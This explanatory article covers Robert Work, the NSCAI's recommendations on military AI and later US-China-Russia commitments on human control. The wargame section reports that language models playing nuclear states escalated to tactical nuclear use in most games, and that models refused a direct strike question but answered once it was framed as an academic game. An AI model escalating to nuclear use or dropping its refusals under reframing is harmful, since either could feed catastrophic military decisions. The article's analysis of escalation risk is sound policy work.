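# Robert Work on military AI talks with China and Russia: risk reduction, confidence-building and arms control

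## Who is Robert Work, and why does he want to discuss military AI with rivals?

Robert Work is a retired US Marine Corps colonel who served as Deputy Secretary of Defense, the second-highest post in the Pentagon, from May 2014 to July 2017. He was later vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body set up by Congress in 2018 and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Work wants the United States to win its competition with China over artificial intelligence (AI). He has also backed talks with China and Russia on the military dangers of AI, and the commission recommended them in its final report of March 2021.

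Work describes his career in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper he wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He spent 27 years on active duty in the Marines, left in 2001, and then worked at another Washington research institute, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. He became Under Secretary of the Navy in May 2009 and left in March 2013 to run CNAS. He then became Deputy Secretary of Defense, serving under three secretaries. At the Pentagon he promoted the "third offset strategy", a plan to counter China and Russia in which people assign tasks on the battlefield and intelligent machines work out how to carry them out. After the commission finished, he joined the board of advisors of its successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt also chaired.

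### A race to win, and a line that rivals may draw elsewhere

At a Pentagon briefing on 9 April 2021, a month after the commission reported, Work told journalists that the United States had to organise itself for a technology competition with China and enter it to win. In Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he explains that the commission split AI into six layers. It judged the United States ahead in talent, hardware and algorithms, and China ahead in data, applications and integration (a coherent strategy for putting all the layers together). Work put the United States ahead overall because he thought its strengths were more central, but he warned that China could draw level in algorithms within five to ten years. He also called the competition a contest of values, because authoritarian governments would use the technology in ways that reflected their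 own principles.

Work spent most of that briefing on winning, but near the end he said he was "fully behind" the commission's recommendations, which included talks with Russia and China. He said the government should adopt them all together.

At a press forum on 12 September 2022, transcribed in the Project for Media and National Security's *AI and National Security Report* (2022), Work began by calling the technology race "a competition that we simply must win". When a reporter asked whether people might lose control of AI, he replied that American forces want AI to help people decide. A US system may devise several ways of doing a task that a human has set, and choose among them, but he said the Pentagon was staying away from any system that could choose its own goals. He did not know where authoritarian governments would draw that line, and thought they might give machines more authority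 than the West would accept. He said this "might be a fruitful area for discussion among all of the competitors", and possibly for arms control, so that nobody built a system able to order a preemptive or retaliatory strike by itself.

David Sanger of the *New York Times* pressed Work on what would happen if a rival took people out of the decision and fought faster as a result. Work declined to forecast the American response, but his "gut sense" was that the United States would do everything it could to keep a human supervising. His answer leaves open whether the United States would maintain that restraint if a rival succeeded without it. That uncertainty gives him a reason to raise the matter with rivals before a war starts.

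Work's reply to the first reporter mixed arms control with confidence-building measures, which specialists treat separately. Arms control means agreed limits on having, developing or using weapons, whether the agreement is legally binding or only political. A confidence-building measure is a notification, a disclosure or an agreed rule of behaviour that lowers the risk of accidental conflict without limiting either side's arsenal. Both can support crisis stability, in which neither side feels pressed to strike first or to escalate during a crisis. Governments can pursue both in official talks, and experts can help prepare for those talks in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between specialists from different countries. Chinese experts had joined several such dialogues on the safety of military AI in the year before the commission reported, and the commissioners took that as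 a possible sign that Beijing wanted official talks.

### How much a weapon does by itself

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy, which Work follows in his CNAS paper, distinguishes weapons mainly by whether a human or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human has already selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

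At the forum, Work gave an example of a semi-autonomous weapon. A commander learns of 50 enemy tanks 150 miles away and orders their destruction. A missile flies to the spot and releases 100 small guided munitions, each of which picks out a tank and attacks it, all within seconds. A human chooses the group of tanks to attack, but not which munition hits which tank.

A weapon that searches for its own targets carries more risk. The US military developed one, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, to hunt for hidden missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched the signatures in its target library. Tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never fielded the weapon because its leaders feared it would hit the wrong things. Work cites the decision as proof of American caution.

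A machine with a human in the loop completes a step and waits for approval, while one with a human on the loop keeps going as someone watches and can stop it. Work's standard example of the second arrangement is Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles. He told the forum that if 100 missiles are coming in, no crew can track them all and rank them by urgency. The crew can so switch Aegis to an automatic mode in which the system selects targets, while an officer in the ship's combat information centre monitors it and can halt it.

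Work wants a human to make a deliberate decision at the start of an attack sequence and a chain of command to answer for the result, but he does not want a human in or on the loop everywhere. In his CNAS paper, he notes that one American bomb releases 40 self-guiding munitions, so approving each attack would take 40 operators with seconds to act. American and Chinese officers discussing "human control" could therefore mean very different things by it, even if both sides were sincere.

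### How a fight could grow though nobody decided that it should

Congress listed "escalation dynamics" among the commission's subjects, according to The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*. The commission's collective answer is in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report. The chapter is about inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows wider or more violent without any government deciding that it should.

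In the chapter, the commissioners warned that if success in battle comes to depend on AI, competition will tempt states to field systems before testing them properly, and to prefer designs that react fast and leave little time for oversight. They doubted that China and Russia tested as rigorously as the United States, and pointed to poorly performing robotic ground vehicles that Russia had sent to Syria. They saw several routes to escalation. A system may fail to do what its designers intended. Two sides' systems may each work as designed but interact in unforeseen ways, because nobody has been able to test them against each other. Machines or people may misread a signal or a movement. And as AI speeds up fighting, there is less time to notice these problems and calm things down.

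Others shared the commission's fears. In a report for CNAS (2021) that the commission cited, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre noted that Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, traces the commission's warning in part to a November 2020 meeting at which arms control experts raised the same fears with its representatives. The Arms Control Association organised that meeting and publishes the magazine Klare was writing in, so it had an interest in the story. Still, the commission's recommendations closely match what the experts asked for.

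An invented naval incident shows how the routes can combine. A Blue destroyer and a Red frigate shadow each other in a disputed strait, each with crewless patrol boats out ahead. Software on a Red boat misclassifies a Blue boat as an attacker and opens fire. The Blue boat is programmed to turn sharply when fired on, and the turn happens to point it at the Red frigate. Both navies have tested their boats, but never against each other's. The frigate's captain thinks the Blue boat is attacking and sends up a helicopter with three people aboard. The destroyer's captain, who has seen shots and then a launch, takes the helicopter for the start of a strike and switches the ship's air defences to automatic. The system classifies the helicopter as a threat, and the supervising officer has a few seconds to spot the mistake before it fires. The three people aboard are killed before either government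 has heard about the first shot. The practical appeal of talks is that they could produce a rule, known to both crews, on how close crewless boats may come to a warship, which could have stopped the escalation near its start.

Work argues in his CNAS paper that better automation might prevent some deadly mistakes. His example is the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. He blames the overloaded commanders, who were dealing with aircraft and gunboats at once beside a commercial air route, and suggests that a system better at combining and processing data might have prevented the disaster. He adds that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan, according to one analysis, and that human operators made most of those errors.

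This is a fair reason to doubt that removing automation makes a crisis safer. But the *Vincennes* was an Aegis ship. Its crew already had the system that Work holds up as his model of supervised autonomy, and they still misjudged what they were looking at. Better identification would help with misread signals, but it would do much less about the risk of untested interactions between two navies' software. A faster system may also leave its supervisors with even less time.

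### What happened in the wargames

No war between two heavily automated forces has tested the commission's account, so the evidence comes mostly from wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the US research institute RAND, describes a wargame set in a future East Asia where China is the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance it, and all sides have autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the machines had escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage".

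Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published a move-by-move account of the game in December 2020. Following its AI's instructions, China used one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, a move the American side saw no point in. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at both fleets, the fleets withdrew and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

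These moves support concerns about misread signals at least as much as concerns about speed. The AI's blockade confused the other side, and attacks on empty vessels seemed low-risk until they drew a response that killed people. However, humans appear to have made the decision to sink the submarine. The game is also relevant to Sanger's question to Work. China left more of its decisions to machines and could choose when to escalate, while Japan and the United States kept people in charge and ended up reacting. This was one game whose results depended on who was playing, and RAND called its report exploratory.

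In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) finds that leaders are less likely to escalate after an attack on a drone than after an attack on a crewed craft. In earlier wargames, which he describes in the national security publication War on the Rocks, every group faced the same shootdown, but some were told that the lost aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew. The drone groups tended to escalate less. This fits Wong's recollection that the RAND game changed once people died. A review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) objects that Lin-Greenberg gathers his evidence one incident at a time. If drones make clashes milder but more frequent, total violence could still rise. His result also concerns what was shot down, so it offers little evidence about the effect of letting a machine decide to shoot.

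The 2026 studies mostly put large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in the role of national leaders, so they are more relevant to the advice a government might take from AI than to weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had models play nuclear-armed states in seven crisis scenarios, some with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Each turn, they could choose from 30 options ranging from surrender to strategic nuclear war. Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026) reports that three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, or 20 of the 21.

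That figure does not seem to hold across different set-ups. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states and expected a similar result. Over several turns the players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and the surprised designers began raising the stakes to see what would change. *Artificial Instinct*, from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a Taiwan Strait exercise of December 2024 in which the human team kept escalating while the AI team tried to limit the confrontation. The institute also reported problems with the AI's reliability and asked for more games.

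The wording of the task also affects how models respond. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of the nine models refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model's use of nuclear weapons in a simulation is therefore weak evidence of how it would answer an officer who asked it directly.

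## Can rivals agree that only humans may order a nuclear strike?

Work thought the most dangerous AI systems that rivals might build were those able to order a preemptive or retaliatory strike by themselves. At a September 2022 forum, according to the Project for Media and National Security transcript, he called them "extraordinarily destabilizing" and said all competitors have an interest in staying away from them. He did not use the word "nuclear", but preemption and retaliation are terms from nuclear strategy, and the commission he had helped to lead had proposed a pledge on nuclear weapons 18 months earlier. The United States and China have since agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia has not joined them.

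### What the commission asked for

In its chapter on autonomous weapons, NSCAI asked the US government to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It wanted the Pentagon to repeat the statement in its next Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out an administration's nuclear policy. This would not have changed American practice, since the president already had to explicitly authorise any use of nuclear weapons. But the commissioners thought a public statement would make rivals less afraid of a surprise attack directed by AI, and might encourage them to make equivalent pledges. NSCAI also wanted Washington to press Russia, China and the other nuclear states for similar statements.

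The proposed pledge covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not everything that leads up to it. The commissioners still wanted AI to help with early warning, detect launches and combine data from several sensors, so that operators could check one sensor's alarm against the others.

A false alarm in 1983 shows both the appeal and the danger of using software to check missile warnings. On 26 September, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because ground radar had not confirmed it and partly because he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Software that compared the satellite data with the radar might have reached the same conclusion. But Petrov was also willing to doubt a computer that reported high confidence, and an officer who knows that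 a machine has already cross-checked a warning has less reason to doubt it. A president could therefore keep sole authority over a launch and still order one because of a machine's mistake.

### Why an unverifiable promise might help

The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify such a joint pledge, but argued that it could still be stabilising. They called the situation "a classic prisoner's dilemma" and reasoned that countries would have less incentive to automate their own launch systems if they were confident that others were not automating theirs.

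That reasoning fits what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too, and automates only out of fear. It does not fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, because confidence in a rival's restraint would then change nothing. The invented numbers below show the difference, with higher numbers being better.

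| | State B restrains | State B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| **State A automates** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose A believes that B will restrain itself with probability p. A's expected value is 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, if it restrains itself, and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, if it automates. The two are equal when p is 0.5, and restraint has the higher expected value above that. Automating is therefore better for A when p is 0.4 (2.4 against 2.2), and restraint is better when p is 0.7 (3.1 against 2.7). A pledge from B that raised A's estimate from 0.4 to 0.7 would therefore move A from automating to restraint, even though A had inspected nothing.

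If the payoff for automating alone rises from 3 to 5, automating gives A 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is one point more than restraint for every value of p. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states automate and get 2 each instead of the 4 each they would get from mutual restraint. Reassurance fails even if A is certain that B will keep its word.

The commission's argument therefore depends on whether a state gains by being the only one to automate. Work's remark implies that it does not, because a machine that could start a nuclear war by mistake also endangers its owner. This is persuasive for a machine that could order a preemptive strike, but less so for one that could only retaliate, because a government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders in the first minutes of a war may think automatic retaliation makes it safer. Such a government also has more to fear from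 being the only one to show restraint. If showing restraint alone is worth 0 to A, instead of 1 as in the original game, A needs to be at least two-thirds sure that B will show restraint before restraint is the better choice.

Even in the assurance game, A learns little from B's pledge. If B secretly plans to automate, it still wants A to hold back, because B then gets 3 instead of 2. B would therefore make the pledge whether or not it meant to keep it. The economist Robert Aumann raised this objection to promises in such games in 1990.

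A promise is more credible if breaking it carries a penalty. When a government writes a pledge into published doctrine and trains its officers to follow it, more people have to know about a breach, and one of them may reveal it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, automating beats restraint by one point, so an expected penalty of more than one point would reverse the choice. But if the penalty is five points and the chance of exposure is one in ten, the expected penalty is only half a point. Secrecy keeps the expected penalty low by making exposure less likely, and the commission thought that legally binding limits on AI would probably need effective verification.

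The commissioners also conceded in a note that some leaders might trust machines to carry out a launch order more than they trust people. Petrov's judgement may have prevented a war, but a leader who wants guaranteed obedience could see an officer like him as a weak point. Automation would appeal to that leader even if every rival showed restraint. The commissioners thought that a political agreement was unlikely to solve this problem, but that offering one would still draw attention to other countries' dangerous behaviour. In that case, the offer would put pressure on a rival without reassuring anyone.

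### The "dead hand" and other reasons for doubt

The commission wrote that Americans widely accept the human-only norm but that it was unclear whether Russia and China shared their concerns. Russia reportedly has a system that comes close to what Work fears, called Perimeter and better known as the "dead hand". Soviet engineers built it in the 1980s to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the leadership in Moscow.

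The journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how the system worked. In a crisis, the leadership would switch it on. Sensors would then watch for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would check whether its links to the top command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners had considered a version without the officers but decided against it.

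In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said in a newspaper interview that Perimeter still existed and was on combat duty. Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, alluded to the "dead hand" in July 2025 during a public quarrel with Donald Trump, who then announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines.

If Hoffman's account still holds, Perimeter probably would not break a human-only pledge, because people switch it on and people launch the rockets. Russia could sign the pledge and keep the system, and foreign governments would have no way of knowing if it later removed the officers. Work's general test for autonomous weapons is whether a human made a deliberate decision at the start of the attack sequence. A fully automatic Perimeter could arguably pass, since a human would have activated it, though his 2022 remark suggests that he would reject such a system. A nuclear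 pledge therefore needs a stricter rule than the one he applies to missiles and torpedoes, such as a requirement that a human approve each decision to launch after the warning has come in.

The evidence about China was thinner. Chinese experts at the Track II meetings had reportedly been hesitant about a commitment to human control of nuclear launches. That is weak evidence of a plan to automate launches, because experts at unofficial meetings cannot commit their government and may be reluctant to go beyond its published positions. More worryingly, the Pentagon has reported that China is moving some of its forces towards launching on warning, which means firing before enemy missiles land. Chinese leaders would then have only minutes to judge an alarm, so a faster machine would look more attractive.

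Eric Schmidt gave another reason at the 2022 forum. He said he was surprised to learn from his work on the commission that the American doctrine of human control over nuclear weapons "is not the same rules in other countries". He did not say which countries he meant or how their rules differed, so his remark supports the commission's doubts but adds little detail. He also expected any attempt to agree on limits for military AI to involve many countries, "all going to disagree".

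### What governments have promised since 2021

The Biden administration made the public statement in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. The Pentagon promised to "maintain a human 'in the loop'" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This is broader than the commission's proposal because "informing" also covers the warning and advice that reach the president. AI can still help with both, but a human must take part in every critical step. Britain and France had joined the United States in a similar commitment earlier that year. The review closely matches the commission's request, but the commission and Work did not necessarily prompt it, since human authorisation was already American policy and arms control experts had also been calling for such a commitment.

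The US government was less consistent in promoting the rule abroad. The State Department included the nuclear commitment in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI, in February 2023, but left it out of the version that other governments endorsed that November.

On 2 May 2024, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, told reporters that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control of nuclear weapons and that Britain and France had done the same. "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation," he added. That September, about 60 countries at a summit in Seoul endorsed a document on military AI that used the broad wording about informing and executing nuclear decisions. China attended but did not endorse the document.

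Two months later, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, China accepted a narrower statement. The White House reported that the two leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the official Chinese summary made the same point. The statement covers only the decision itself, not early warning or targeting, and it doesn't define control or provide a way to check compliance. Still, the two rivals had publicly accepted the same rule, which is most of what the commission had hoped to get from China.

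The Lima position was only a line in a meeting summary, so the next president could have dropped it. Congress made the American side of it more durable in December 2024 by writing into the annual defence act that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

Trump returned to the subject with Xi in 2026, but the public accounts of their meetings are less precise. After a summit in Beijing in May, Trump said he had received "a very positive response" on denuclearisation. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, in Arms Control Today, notes that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement. In September the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and to open a channel for reporting incidents,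 according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a third version, in which neither country should start a "major military operation" unless a human is involved.

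These versions describe different rules. If humans must be involved in every military decision, the United States already breaks the agreement, at least on a strict reading. Work told the 2022 forum that the United States had decided to let machines defend against cyberattacks because people cannot keep up with attacks that take microseconds. A rule limited to "major" actions avoids that problem, but Bessent did not say what counts as major. A nuclear strike surely would, though he did not mention nuclear weapons.

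The Shenzhen wording therefore covers more kinds of military action than the Lima wording, but requires less of the human. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation without time to examine it is "involved" in the decision, but it would be harder to say that the officer controls it.

The Chinese account is vaguer still. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He does not refer to military or nuclear decisions, and Xinhua presents the idea as something Xi called for, without mentioning an agreement. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work. The evidence for a specifically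 military agreement thus comes mainly from Bessent's interview. The Lima commitment, which both governments published, remains the clearer statement of what China has accepted on nuclear weapons.

### Where Russia stands

Russia is not a party to any of these commitments. Its nuclear doctrine, which Vladimir Putin reissued on 19 November 2024, three days after the Lima meeting, gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is close to American policy before 2022, which named a human decision-maker but did not expressly rule out a machine. This omission matters more in Russia, because Perimeter exists for when the president is dead or out of reach.

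Putin was also in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, for a summit with Trump and Xi. In their joint statement, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The statement did not mention AI or human control. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable for the dialogue, and that Putin told journalists afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

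Experience gives little reason to rely on such a declaration. Russia joined the other four recognised nuclear powers in the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022. It invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and Putin put his nuclear forces on heightened alert within days.

The promised dialogue at least gives Washington and Beijing an occasion to ask Putin to accept the sentence that Xi accepted in Lima. If officers still staff the Perimeter bunker, Russia could agree without changing anything, so by Aumann's argument its agreement would be weak evidence of its plans. A refusal would be more informative, though Russia might also refuse in order to keep its enemies uncertain about what would happen if they killed its leaders.

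## Which talks and confidence-building measures were proposed, and have they been tried?

The commission wanted governments to hold regular talks about dangers that a promise to let only humans order a nuclear strike would not address, such as two uncrewed patrol boats shooting at each other in a disputed strait. It suggested three technical measures that might come out of the talks. Work backed the recommendations as a whole in April 2021, but the details come from the commission.

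### The plan for talks with Russia and China

The United States could have added AI to its existing Strategic Security Dialogue with Russia without creating a new institution. Officials from several departments on each side met there to clear up misunderstandings about strategic weapons and make inadvertent escalation less likely. NSCAI noted that they had mostly discussed nuclear arms control and doctrine but had recently moved on to space security and new technologies.

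Washington had no equivalent with China, which had resisted American attempts to create one for nearly a decade. Beijing has long argued that the two countries with by far the largest nuclear arsenals should make the first concessions, and a weaker power has reason to keep its rival uncertain. The commission thought China might be more willing to talk about AI, and wanted a US-China dialogue that included military, diplomatic and security officials from both sides. Diplomats who promise that a navy will behave predictably need its officers to tell them what its boats do when their signals are jammed.

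The commission wanted the officials to explain their military doctrines, including how they planned to use autonomous weapons. The Americans would also press for rigorous testing and warn that unsafe systems could start a conflict nobody wanted. Finally, each side would say where it feared a conventional war might escalate rapidly. If Chinese officers said, for example, that they would treat the loss of a certain radar as preparation for a nuclear attack, American planners would know to keep automated weapons away from it.

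Both sides would have reasons to exaggerate or hide those fears. A government that wants to protect a base can claim that any attack on it would be catastrophic, and one that admits a real fear shows its enemy where to apply pressure. The part of the agenda on testing has a different weakness, because the commission assumed that American testing was better, and Chinese and Russian officials could easily take that as a lecture.

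### Rules for machines that meet at sea

The commission hoped these talks would lead to a permanent dialogue on confidence-building measures. Its main example was an "international autonomous incidents agreement", for which it cited Horowitz and Scharre's January 2021 paper, *AI and International Stability*. The model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their warships. In 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan.

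The 1972 agreement required ships to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and refrain from simulated attacks, and the two navies met every year to go over incidents. It did not limit the size of either navy or set a minimum distance between ships, leaving captains to judge what distance was safe. Programmers of uncrewed boats cannot rely on a captain's judgement, so an agreement for autonomous systems would probably need the precise numbers that the 1972 negotiators avoided.

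A hypothetical encounter shows what such rules could do. A Blue survey boat and a Red patrol boat, both uncrewed, detect each other at four nautical miles. Each is heading straight for the other at 20 knots, so they will meet in six minutes. Red's software sends its boat to within 200 metres of any unknown vessel to photograph it. Blue's software treats an approach that close as an attempt to seize the boat and turns on a jammer. Red's software classifies jamming as a hostile act and opens fire. The operators ashore are each watching dozens of boats, and Blue's operator first notices a problem when the survey boat stops transmitting.

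Now suppose the two navies have agreed on some rules. Uncrewed boats broadcast a signal that identifies them as uncrewed. When two come within one nautical mile of each other, both slow to five knots and turn right. They keep their jammers and weapons off unless a human orders otherwise. The boats reach the one-mile limit after four and a half minutes and turn away. Even if both failed to turn, they would take about six minutes to cover the last mile at the lower speed, instead of 90 seconds, so their operators would have time to notice the problem and call each other.

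Red could exploit the same rules. If Blue's boats always turn away at one mile, Red can use a cheap boat to push expensive ones out of a strait. Blue would then want exceptions, and would probably want to keep them secret so that Red could not plan around them. But each secret exception would undermine the agreement's purpose, which is to let each side predict what the other's boats will do.

The two sides would also have to agree on what an uncrewed vessel is. In December 2016, while Work was at the Pentagon, a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater glider off the Philippines. The Pentagon said the glider was a sovereign American vessel, while China's defence ministry called it an unidentified device that might have endangered shipping. China returned it after five days. An incidents agreement could at least settle whether a navy may pick up another country's uncrewed craft.

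Rules help less when one side intends to cause trouble. The 1972 agreement also requires aircraft to be cautious around each other over the sea, but it did not prevent an encounter over the Black Sea in March 2023. According to the US military, Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone, and one then struck its propeller. Russia denied that the aircraft had touched. The two defence ministers spoke the next day, and the United States did not retaliate.

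In 2014 the United States and China agreed on rules for encounters between their warships, and a year later they extended them to military aircraft. They wrote the rules for crewed craft, but adding an annex on uncrewed craft might be easier than negotiating a new agreement that included Russia.

### Tripwires and locks

The commission's second measure was "automated escalation tripwires", limits in a weapon's software that would stop it from escalating in certain situations until a human intervenes. The commission's example was the use of nuclear weapons. Other situations might be firing on a crewed ship or crossing a border.

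A tripwire works only if the machine can detect when it has reached it. Suppose a boat needs human approval before firing on a crewed vessel, and its software recognises crewed vessels 95 percent of the time. Over 40 independent encounters with crewed vessels, the chance that it fails to recognise at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. A simpler condition, such as requiring approval before firing at anything, avoids this problem but removes much of the military value of an autonomous boat.

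The boat also has to be able to contact a human. If it stops whenever it loses contact, an enemy can disable it with a jammer. If it continues without an answer, the tripwire fails when communications are at their worst. Each government would also have to trust that the other had installed the tripwires and would leave them on during a war, which is hard to check from outside.

As a third measure, the commission wanted research into features that would prevent unauthorised people from using an autonomous weapon or reprogramming its key settings. It suggested that the United States might share some of these methods with Russia and China.

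The precedent was the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. According to the commission, the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Sharing it made sense because a lock makes a rival's bomb safer without making it more powerful or accurate.

The commission said it was unclear whether AI has an equivalent, meaning a technology that could reduce accidental escalation by an AI system without greatly improving the system's military performance. For example, a digital lock could keep a thief from using a captured drone, but it would not stop the owner's software from mistaking a fishing boat for a warship. A method that corrected that mistake would also make the weapon better at finding warships. If a suitable technology appeared, the commission wanted the government to decide case by case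 whether to share it.

This seriously limits what rivals can share with each other, though it applies less to test procedures than to software. A checklist for testing how a boat behaves when it loses contact might prevent accidents while revealing little about how to build a better boat.

### What governments and experts have tried

The Russian part of the plan had less than a year to work. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin relaunched the forum in June 2021 as the Strategic Stability Dialogue, and their officials set up a working group on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a title broad enough to include AI. The United States suspended the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The three-way dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised in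 Shenzhen could eventually replace the forum, but the three leaders did not say it would cover AI.

Official US-China talks on AI began in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The agencies China listed as taking part covered science, industry and internet regulation, but not defence. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The Biden administration left office without holding a second round.

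Unofficial talks went further into military questions. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led it in its early years. The participants later worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, a modest but useful result because two militaries can understand terms like "human control" differently.

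In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to new official talks on AI. The first session took place that September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles economic policy, in New York. American officials there proposed a system for notifying each other of national security incidents involving AI, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

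Both governments confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel after Xi's visit to Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are almost identical except that Washington's says "super intelligence" where Beijing's says "AI". The close match suggests that officials negotiated the text. Neither announcement defines an incident, so the channel might cover a collision between two autonomous boats, or only problems such as an AI system escaping its developer's control.

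In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described an agenda that leaned towards the second kind of problem. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments had planned another exchange for November, but Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit, as AsiaOne reports it, does not mention a separate session of the dialogue.

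After Xi's visit, the US and Chinese militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing and managing crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). On 2 and 3 November, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy and a Chinese senior colonel led annual talks in Washington on crisis communication. The summary in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) does not mention AI. By mid-November, disagreements within the Trump administration were slowing the memorandum, according to a South China Morning Post story cited in Tserkovny's *The US and China Prepare a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents* (2026) in the Russian magazine Profile.

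Economic officials appear to lead the AI dialogue between the United States and China, and the two countries' military dialogue does not appear to cover AI. The commission wanted soldiers and diplomats to discuss autonomous weapons together, but there is no public sign that they have done so.

### Are such talks worth having?

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the incident channel are better judged as confidence-building measures, since they have no means of enforcement or verification and so are not arms control. The lack of inspectors is less damaging to a confidence-building measure. A navy that follows rules for encounters at sea also protects its own boats, and the other side can see when a boat breaks the rules, but a secret change to a boat's software is much harder to notice.

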